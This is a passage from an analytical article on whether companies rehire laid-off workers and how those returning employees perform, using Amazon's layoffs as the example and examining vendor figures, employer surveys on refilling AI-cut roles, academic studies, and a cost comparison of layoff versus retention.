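Visier sells software for analyzing workforce data, so it has a reason to present rehiring as an expensive mistake. In its article, Visier estimates that rehiring cost the finance industry $19 million in 2024. The estimate assumes 83,000 layoffs, a rehire rate of 7.5%, an average salary of $100,000, and raises three percentage points higher for returning workers than for colleagues who stayed. But at that salary, the 83,000 people had been paid a total of $8.3 billion a year. The extra pay for those who returned is about 0.2% of that,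 which is too little to be a strong argument against the layoffs.

The 142 organizations are not a random sample either. They are probably Visier's customers, and companies that pay to analyze their workforce may keep better track of former employees than others.

### What 5.3% would mean for Amazon

If Amazon rehired 5.3% of the 30,000 people it laid off, 1,590 would return. Rehiring 1,500 would therefore be roughly normal for a large company, even though the announcement would sound dramatic. Rehiring 6,000 would be unusual and would need explaining.

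This estimate is not a forecast. Fewer than 30,000 people probably left, because some transferred to other jobs at Amazon. If 22,500 left, about 1,190 would return at the same rate. The rate also varies between employers. At the 7.5% that Visier used for finance, 2,250 of 30,000 people would return.

Amazon is also much larger than the companies in the study, which averaged about 17,000 employees. A larger company has more vacancies that might suit a former employee, which could raise its rehire rate. But Amazon is hiring heavily in AI, and many of the people it laid off worked in recruiting, retail or management, which could lower the rate.

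It is also too early to count rehires. The October 2025 group in Washington state left in late January 2026, so Visier's 15-month window would end in late April 2027. For people who left between late April and late June 2026, it would end between July and September 2027. The August emails came at a plausible time for rehiring, within about seven months of both groups' departures.

### Why some studies find much higher rates

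Visier's 5.3% looks low beside the rates in *Recall and Unemployment* (Fujita and Moscarini, 2017). The paper used a large US government survey covering 1990 to 2013 and found that more than 40% of people who went from a job into unemployment later returned to their last employer. Even among those with no indication that they would be called back, about 20% returned.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of jobs. The 40% includes temporary layoffs, such as a factory sending workers home until orders pick up. According to the American Economic Association's *Back to work* (2017), return rates are high in manufacturing, construction, seasonal retail and small towns. Moscarini gave the example of an electrician in a small town, where perhaps only a couple of companies could offer work. A laid-off software engineer in Seattle has more employers to choose from.

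The economists also started with a different group of people. Their 40% leaves out people who went straight to another job and people who left the labor force immediately, as retirees do. Including the second group lowers the rate to about 30%. Visier started with everyone a company had laid off, including those who found a new job the following week and had little reason to return.

A study that Fujita and Moscarini cite is closer to Amazon's situation. It followed workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Massachusetts in the early 1990s and qualified for expensive retraining, so presumably nobody expected their employers to take them back. Only 4% returned. The study is old and covers one state, but its result is close to Visier's. Another study found a higher rate in Austria, where 19% of people who had permanently lost their jobs went back to their former employers.

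Temporary layoffs can also become permanent. Gertler and colleagues found in *Temporary Layoffs, Loss-of-Recall* that a sizable fraction of people on temporary layoff later reported having lost their jobs for good.

Only 3% of returning workers changed occupation, compared with more than half of those who found a new employer. The study is therefore a poor guide to companies that cut one kind of job and hire for another, as Amazon has partly done.

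### ADP's figure for new hires

Boomerang employees made up 35% of new hires in March 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, according to *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* by Nela Richardson (2025), chief economist at the payroll company ADP. In the information sector, they made up nearly two-thirds of new hires, twice the share of a year before.

ADP defines returning employees as people who were once active on an employer's payroll, became inactive and then returned. The definition doesn't depend on why they left, so it covers people who resigned, people who were laid off and people whose work stopped for a while. Richardson's article gives no minimum time away and mentions no exclusion for seasonal or project workers, so a ski instructor who returns to the same resort every December would seem to count each time.

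Another figure in the article suggests that such workers may matter a lot. Boomerang employees account for 2% of active employees but 31% of new hires on average since 2018. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees hires 35 people a month, close to the usual US rate, and 11 of them are former employees. If all the returning employees stayed, the company would have 66 boomerang employees after six months, or more than 6% of its staff. Either ADP stops counting people as boomerang employees soon after they return, or many of them leave again quickly, as seasonal workers do. The article doesn't explain which.

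The information sector, the Census Bureau's Sector 51, includes film, sound recording, broadcasting and telecommunications as well as software publishing and data processing, so it differs from the technology industry. A camera operator who returns to a studio's payroll for each new production would meet ADP's definition each time. An earlier ADP Research Institute report described short-term payroll employees in general as typically seasonal or on-call. Freelancers would not raise the figure, because they are not on the payroll.

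The two-thirds figure also covers only one month, March. Over the previous 12 months, boomerang employees averaged 45% of new hires in the sector. A few large productions or one big employer could have caused part of the jump.

Even the national increase may not mean that more people returned. If 31 people returned in March of both years but total hires fell from 100 to 89, their share of hires would rise from 31% to 35%. Richardson thought the trend showed that both workers and employers had become more cautious. She also suggested that some people who changed jobs during the pandemic had been disappointed by their new ones, which would give those who had resigned a reason to return.

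### Google and Salesforce

At Google, about 20% of the AI software engineers hired in 2025 were returning employees, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*, which cites CNBC. A Google spokesperson confirmed the figure, and the share was higher than in previous years, according to Storyboard18's *1 in 5 Google AI hires in 2025 were former employees* (2025).

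Neither article says how many of these engineers had resigned and how many Google had laid off. Many had probably left by choice, since AI engineers were in demand elsewhere, though TechRadar notes that Google had a large pool of former employees to draw on after cutting about 12,000 people in early 2023.

Readers also can't work out from the 20% how many laid-off workers went back, because neither article gives the total number of engineers hired. If Google hired 1,000 engineers, 200 of them were returning. Even if Google had laid off all 200 in 2023, they would be less than 2% of the 12,000 people it laid off. Amazon could report a similar share of returning AI engineers without having rehired many of the people it laid off.

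Salesforce, which sells business software, looks more like Amazon because it cut staff and then hired within the same year. It cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff, in January 2023. By September it had 3,300 openings in sales, engineering and its data cloud product, according to *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff is hiring again* (Royle, 2023). Chief executive Marc Benioff said many of the new hires would be former employees.

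Benioff seems to have been thinking mainly of people who had resigned. He described an event for former employees who were working at other companies, where his message was "it's okay, come back". He had also recently rehired senior people from the technology companies Snowflake and Twilio. Some of them could have lost their jobs at Salesforce in January and found new ones by the summer, but most had probably left earlier.

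Royle calculated that the new openings would restore 40% of the jobs Salesforce had cut. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure doesn't show how many laid-off workers returned or whether Salesforce was filling the same jobs. About a third of the new hires were to work on the data cloud product, and the chief operating officer, Brian Millham, said the company wanted a "surge" in its most successful areas. Salesforce did not publish how many laid-off people it rehired.

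People who resign may be more likely to return than people who are laid off. Royle cites two surveys, by the payroll company Paychex and the software company UKG, in which about a quarter of people who had quit during or after the pandemic went back to their old employers. Surveys are less reliable than company records, and these covered an unusual period, so the gap between 25% and Visier's 5.3% is probably exaggerated. The gap still gives some reason to suspect that most returning employees had resigned.

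### Surveys of employers that cut jobs for AI

Several surveys have asked employers whether they regretted cutting jobs because of AI or later refilled them. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) has the most dramatic results. The staffing firm Robert Half reported its US results in *The AI hiring paradox*. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covered Robert Half's Canadian survey and one by the software company Orgvue.

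| Survey | Sponsor's business | Who answered | What they reported | Who or what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Help for laid-off workers | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past 12 months | 32.7% had refilled 25% to 50% of the roles they cut for AI, and 35.6% had refilled more than half | Employers with no recent layoffs |
| Robert Half, United States, 2026 | Staffing | More than 2,000 hiring managers | Three in ten had cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back | Businesses with fewer than 10 employees |
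| Robert Half, Canada | Staffing | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of those who had cut positions after adopting AI had added back the same or very similar ones | From the 34%, managers who had made no such cuts |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Workforce planning software | More than 1,000 senior business leaders | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those called it the wrong decision | Whether anyone refilled the jobs |

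None of these results shows what share of laid-off workers got their jobs back. If an employer cuts ten customer service roles and later fills five of them with people who had never worked there, it has refilled half of the roles without rehiring anyone it laid off.

Coverage of the Careerminds survey often treated rehiring for a role as rehiring the person who had held it. Colletta (2026) wrote on the trade site Recruiting News Network that about two-thirds of the organizations surveyed had rehired some of the employees they laid off. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 35.6% had rehired more than half of those they fired because of AI. Careerminds made this mistake easy, because one of its own headings refers to rehiring "laid-off employees" while the results below it are about roles.

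Colletta also said all 600 respondents' organizations had laid off workers because of AI, but Careerminds put that share at just over three in four, or at least 450 people. According to Innovative Human Capital, the survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026 and covered people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Yet 2.1% of companies reportedly waited more than a year to refill the roles, so some respondents must have been thinking of earlier layoffs or misunderstood the question.

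Another heading in the Careerminds article claims that 75% of organizations found that AI layoffs cost more than they saved, but according to the text below it, 30.9% lost money by bringing roles back and another 42.4% broke even. Careerminds sells a product for planning such decisions, so it benefits if employers believe layoffs usually go wrong.

Robert Half has described its "three in ten" figure in two conflicting ways. *The AI hiring paradox* says that three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back, and Fortune (2026) repeated that version. But Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* says that three in ten of the employers that had cut positions later added them back.

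Suppose 400 of 1,000 employers cut positions because of AI, roughly the share in Orgvue's survey. In the first version, 300 of those 400 added positions back. In the second, only 120 did. The second seems more likely because it matches how Canadian HR Reporter described the very similar Canadian result. In either version, an employer that restored one position seems to count the same as one that restored a hundred.

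TechSpot reported that the US share was highest in finance, at 44%, followed by human resources at 35% and technology at 32%. It also wrote that companies had "rehired employees", again reporting a finding about roles as if it were about people. Around 40% of the managers said AI could not replace knowledge of how the organization worked, and 38% had underestimated how much human checking AI would need.

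However, companies restored some positions for reasons other than AI's failures. In Canada, 38% of managers gave growing business demand as a reason for adding positions back, the same share that said AI needed more oversight than expected. An employer that cuts two of ten jobs because of AI may need ten people again if its sales grow by 25%, even if the software works as planned.

These surveys also cover decisions employers made with the AI tools of 2025 and early 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so employers that cut jobs later may have less reason to reverse the cuts. But they may also try to automate harder work, which could lead to just as many mistakes.

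The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. The people who lost their jobs may not benefit, because Forrester also expected most companies to use the opportunity to hire cheaper workers abroad, according to TechSpot.

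## Do returning employees do better than new hires?

Returning employees do about as well as new hires, and sometimes slightly better. The advantage seems to come mostly from people who resigned and later returned. Laid-off workers who are rehired probably do no better than new hires, but researchers have rarely studied them separately.

### Why returning might help, and why the advantage might fade

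Besides having a record with the employer, a former employee knows the company's tools and procedures, and whom to ask when something breaks. This knowledge can matter even for highly skilled people. *In with the Old* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which heart surgeons had worse results at hospitals where they had less experience, regardless of how experienced they were overall.

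People can also learn useful things while they are away. *Navigating the boomerang mobility process* (Dlouhy, 2025), a research review, lists better skills among the benefits that earlier writers suggested.

A returning employee's advantage shrinks as software changes, colleagues leave, and new hires learn what the returning employee already knew. An engineer who left AWS before it rebuilt the software behind Bedrock would return to unfamiliar code. The reasons for leaving, such as Amazon's pay or office attendance rule, may also remain.

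Colleagues may not welcome a returning employee. A 2025 study of professional basketball found that players gave less help to returning teammates they had played with before, according to UC Davis' *Can You Go Home Again*. They helped even less if they had played together longer and the team had suffered after the teammate left. Colleagues may be kinder to someone who was laid off, since that person didn't choose to leave.

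### What the two largest studies found

Keller and colleagues studied the US offices of a large health care company from 2009 to 2016. In *Welcome Back* (2021), Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues studied management trainees at a large US retail chain. Both teams used performance ratings that managers had discussed with one another to keep their standards consistent.

| | Keller and colleagues | Arnold and colleagues |
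|---|---|---|
| Returning employees | 2,053, in many kinds of job | 1,318 management trainees |
| Comparison group | 10,858 new hires | 20,850 new hires and 8,546 people promoted from within |
| Follow-up | First job after returning, about two years on average | Up to four years |
| Ratings at first | 0.09 standard deviations higher than new hires | No clear difference |
| Ratings later | No sign that the advantage faded | Behind both groups from the second year |
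| Leaving again | Resigned at a similar rate, but the company fired them at a 33% higher rate | About twice as likely to leave as either group |

Boomerang employees' advantage of 0.09 standard deviations at the health care company is small. It would be about a tenth of a point on the original scale of 0 to 9. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen boomerang employee would outperform a randomly chosen new hire about 53% of the time. But the company promoted boomerang employees from their first job at 1.55 times the rate of new hires, so its managers seem to have valued them.

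Boomerang employees may have received higher ratings because the managers who rehired them favored them. Keller and colleagues tested this on employees who got a new manager, and found that boomerang employees then did better relative to new hires, not worse.

The retail chain's differences were small too. New hires were about 4% ahead by the third year, and only 82 boomerang managers had a rating in the fourth. During the study, 36.6% of boomerang managers left again, compared with 33.5% of new hires and 20.9% of those promoted from within. Unlike these percentages, the finding that boomerang managers were twice as likely to leave accounts for ratings and for how long each person was in the data.

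Arnold and colleagues also compared boomerang managers' performance ratings before they left and after they returned. The average was 3.15 out of 5 before and 3.19 after, and 62% got the same rating in their first review back as in their last one before leaving. Old reviews therefore seem to be a fair guide to how returning managers will perform, although matching ratings are common on a five-point scale when most people score near the middle.

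Swider, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Employees on the rebound*, found a weaker link between past and later performance among National Basketball Association (NBA) players who returned to a former team. The correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study compared these players with their own earlier records rather than with new players. Arnold and colleagues calculated that performance was also 0.71 standard deviations lower after the return, but athletes slow down with age in a way that office workers don't.

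In the basketball study, returning players did better if they had chosen to leave than if the team had let them go, and better if they returned to the same coach. Similarly, Keller and colleagues found that in health care, boomerang employees who returned to their old manager had ratings 0.35 standard deviations above those of other boomerang employees. But this group was only about 30 people, or 6% of the boomerang employees whose earlier jobs they could trace.

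### Does the type of job explain the conflict?

The type of job may explain part of the conflict between the health care and retail results. Stores in the same chain probably run similarly, so a new trainee can soon catch up with a returning one. Staff at the health care company told the researchers that it took at least two years to know the company well.

However, Keller and colleagues found a larger advantage in jobs with more administration or more sensitive dealings with colleagues. Store managers presumably do plenty of both, so returning employees should have had the larger advantage at the retail chain. Their finding that boomerang employees had less of an advantage in teams with many recent hires fits the retail results better, because a chain that loses managers quickly would have many such teams. The longer follow-up in retail isn't enough to explain the conflict, because new hires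 there had already pulled ahead in the second year.

Keller and colleagues expected returning employees to have a larger advantage over new hires in jobs that require close coordination with coworkers, such as software development. They didn't find this, but they did find a larger advantage in administrative jobs such as IT project management. Amazon might therefore gain a little more from rehiring a project manager than from rehiring an engineer.

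Keeping employees may be better than rehiring former ones or hiring new ones. Keller and colleagues compared boomerang employees with people who had held the same jobs and stayed. Only 35% of the boomerang employees had better ratings on their return than those who stayed. On average, the boomerang employees had also moved up 0.71 pay grades, compared with 1.24 for those who stayed. People who stay aren't a random group, but the result gives Amazon a reason to try internal transfers before it lays people off.

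### Do the findings apply to laid-off workers?

The health care study is the only one of the three with much evidence on this. Keller and colleagues could trace the earlier jobs of 509 boomerang employees, and 53% of them (about 270) had left in a staff reduction or a divestiture, the sale of part of a company. Some people in the units that were sold may have kept the same job under a new owner, so probably fewer than 270 were laid off.

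Those who had resigned had ratings 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who had left involuntarily. The 509 people as a group were about 0.10 above new hires. That would put those who had resigned about 0.25 above new hires and the others about 0.04 below. These estimates are rough because the figures come from separate analyses, but Keller and colleagues also concluded that the involuntary group should do no worse than other new hires.

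The retail study has almost nothing on layoffs. Of the 975 boomerang managers whose reason for leaving was clear, 95% had left voluntarily. The other 5%, about 49 people, had left for reasons such as lateness or breaking company rules. Arnold and colleagues excluded people whose store had closed from this part of the analysis. Managers who had left voluntarily had an advantage of 0.11 points over new hires in the first year, but it later disappeared.

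It isn't clear why laid-off workers would do worse than people who resigned. Companies may lay off their weaker staff, but the gap in the health care study remained about the same after controlling for earlier ratings. Another possibility is that laid-off workers feel less attached to the employer.

*Individual Layoff History Impacts Voluntary Turnover* (Davis, Trevor and Feng, 2014) found that people were 65% more likely to quit their first job after a layoff than they had been to quit before the layoff. Worse jobs and lower satisfaction explained only about 10% of the effect. People with a history of layoffs were also more likely to look for other work while employed and to accept offers they hadn't sought. But most of these people had presumably joined new employers, so the result may not apply to those who return to the company that laid them off.

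The people who return are also likely to be among the least resentful. In a 2025 survey for INTOO, which sells services for laid-off workers, 71% of laid-off workers said they would never go back to their former employer, according to Allwork.Space's *Global report warns poorly managed layoffs cause lasting business consequences* (2025). That is higher than the 58% in Glassdoor's 2023 poll.

Results may also depend on how an employer chooses whom to rehire. The health care company didn't actively recruit former employees during the study, and its hiring managers couldn't see applicants' old ratings. But Amazon's recruiters chose whom to contact and seem to have some information about how people left. In the health care study, returning employees whose ratings before leaving were one standard deviation higher tended to have ratings 0.12 standard deviations higher after returning. If Amazon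 invited only laid-off workers whose old ratings were one standard deviation above average, they might do about 0.08 standard deviations better than new hires, instead of 0.04 worse.

Amazon's laid-off workers could also return sooner than the people in these studies, who had been away for an average of 2.8 years in health care and 1.8 years in retail. A shorter absence should help if knowledge goes out of date quickly, but Arnold and colleagues found no clear link between time away and later ratings.

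### Resignations among those who stay

A company that lays people off may also lose employees it wanted to keep. Trevor and Nyberg's study of about 200 companies, *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (2008), found that companies that cut staff had more resignations afterwards. Those that laid off just 0.5% of their workforce had average turnover of 13%, 2.6 percentage points more than usual, according to Managerial Econ's *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008).

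University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* repeats a more popular version of the result, that cutting 1% of staff raises voluntary turnover by 31%. That increase is relative, so a 10.4% rate would rise to about 13.6%, not to 41.4%.

If turnover rose by 2.6 percentage points among the roughly 320,000 corporate employees who remained at Amazon after the two large rounds of layoffs, about 8,300 more people would resign in a year. The real number could be higher, because Amazon cut far more than 0.5% of its corporate staff, or lower, because technology workers in Seattle were reluctant to leave their jobs in 2026. Amazon might welcome some resignations, since it wanted fewer staff and wouldn't have to pay severance.

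But the people who resign may be the ones the company most wants to keep. A study of about a million workers at a US retail chain found that layoff announcements quickly led to more resignations, according to UBC's *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*. High performers reacted more strongly than low performers. Christian (2023) reported in *'I'm next, I need to save myself'* that the high performers' resignation rate rose from about 1.5% to 2% in the six months after the cuts.

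The company can limit the damage. Trevor and Nyberg found that the effect was weaker where procedures were fair or employees had stronger ties to the organization. It was stronger where the company had invested in career development, perhaps because those employees could more easily find other jobs.

In *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*, an analysis for Glassdoor, Martin (2025) looked at 304 layoffs at 197 companies. The number of current employees looking for jobs on the site rose by 40% after a layoff. Many of them probably stayed, but their reviews also became more critical. A second round of layoffs had about twice the effect on reviews in its first four months. Martin estimated that lower engagement and extra resignations cost companies 5.2% of payroll in the first year. Glassdoor sells services to employers that want a better reputation, so it has a reason to emphasize this cost.

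### What does it cost to lay off an engineer and rehire them?

Suppose a company has little work for an engineer now but will need the same skills in eight months. It can keep the engineer, or lay them off and hire them back. The table uses Amazon's 90-day notice period and its severance formula from 2022 and 2023. The other figures are assumptions. The example also assumes the engineer does no work during the notice period and is willing to return.

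| Cost | Assumption | Keep the engineer | Lay off and rehire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and stock | $20,000 a month | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| Severance | Five years of service, so ten weeks at $3,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Recruiting | Time of recruiters and interviewers | $0 | $20,000 |
| Lost knowledge | Half the normal output for two months after returning | $0 | $20,000 |
| Vacancy | The missing work was worth half the cost of employing the engineer | $0 | $80,000 |
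| **Total** | | **$160,000** | **$210,000** |

Here the layoff costs $50,000 more than keeping the engineer. The result depends on the assumed value of the missing work, which could change the total by as much as $160,000. Doubling the severance would change it by only $30,000. If the engineer would have done nothing useful for eight months, the layoff saves $30,000. The two options cost the same if the missing work was worth about 19% of the cost of employing the engineer.

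Under the table's assumptions, the layoff would save money only if the company went more than 13 months without needing the engineer.

The same engineer may not come back, because large companies rehire only about one in 20 of the people they lay off. If a new hire produced half the normal output for six months, the cost of lost knowledge would rise from $20,000 to $60,000. The layoff would then cost $10,000 more than keeping the original engineer, even if that engineer would have done nothing useful for eight months.

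The table also leaves out resignations by other employees. Amazon's estimated 8,300 extra resignations would be about 0.28 per role cut. If replacing each person who resigned cost $80,000 in recruiting and lost output, that would add about $22,000 per layoff. Martin's estimate implies about $94,000 per layoff if the engineer's salary is typical and the company cuts 8.6% of its staff, as Amazon did. His figure is higher partly because it includes the cost of employees who stay but care less about their work.

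Managers make this choice without knowing whether they will need the engineer again. If they never do, the company saves $20,000 a month after the notice period, minus the value of any work that no longer gets done. A company could therefore lose money on the engineers it has to replace and still save money on the layoffs overall.
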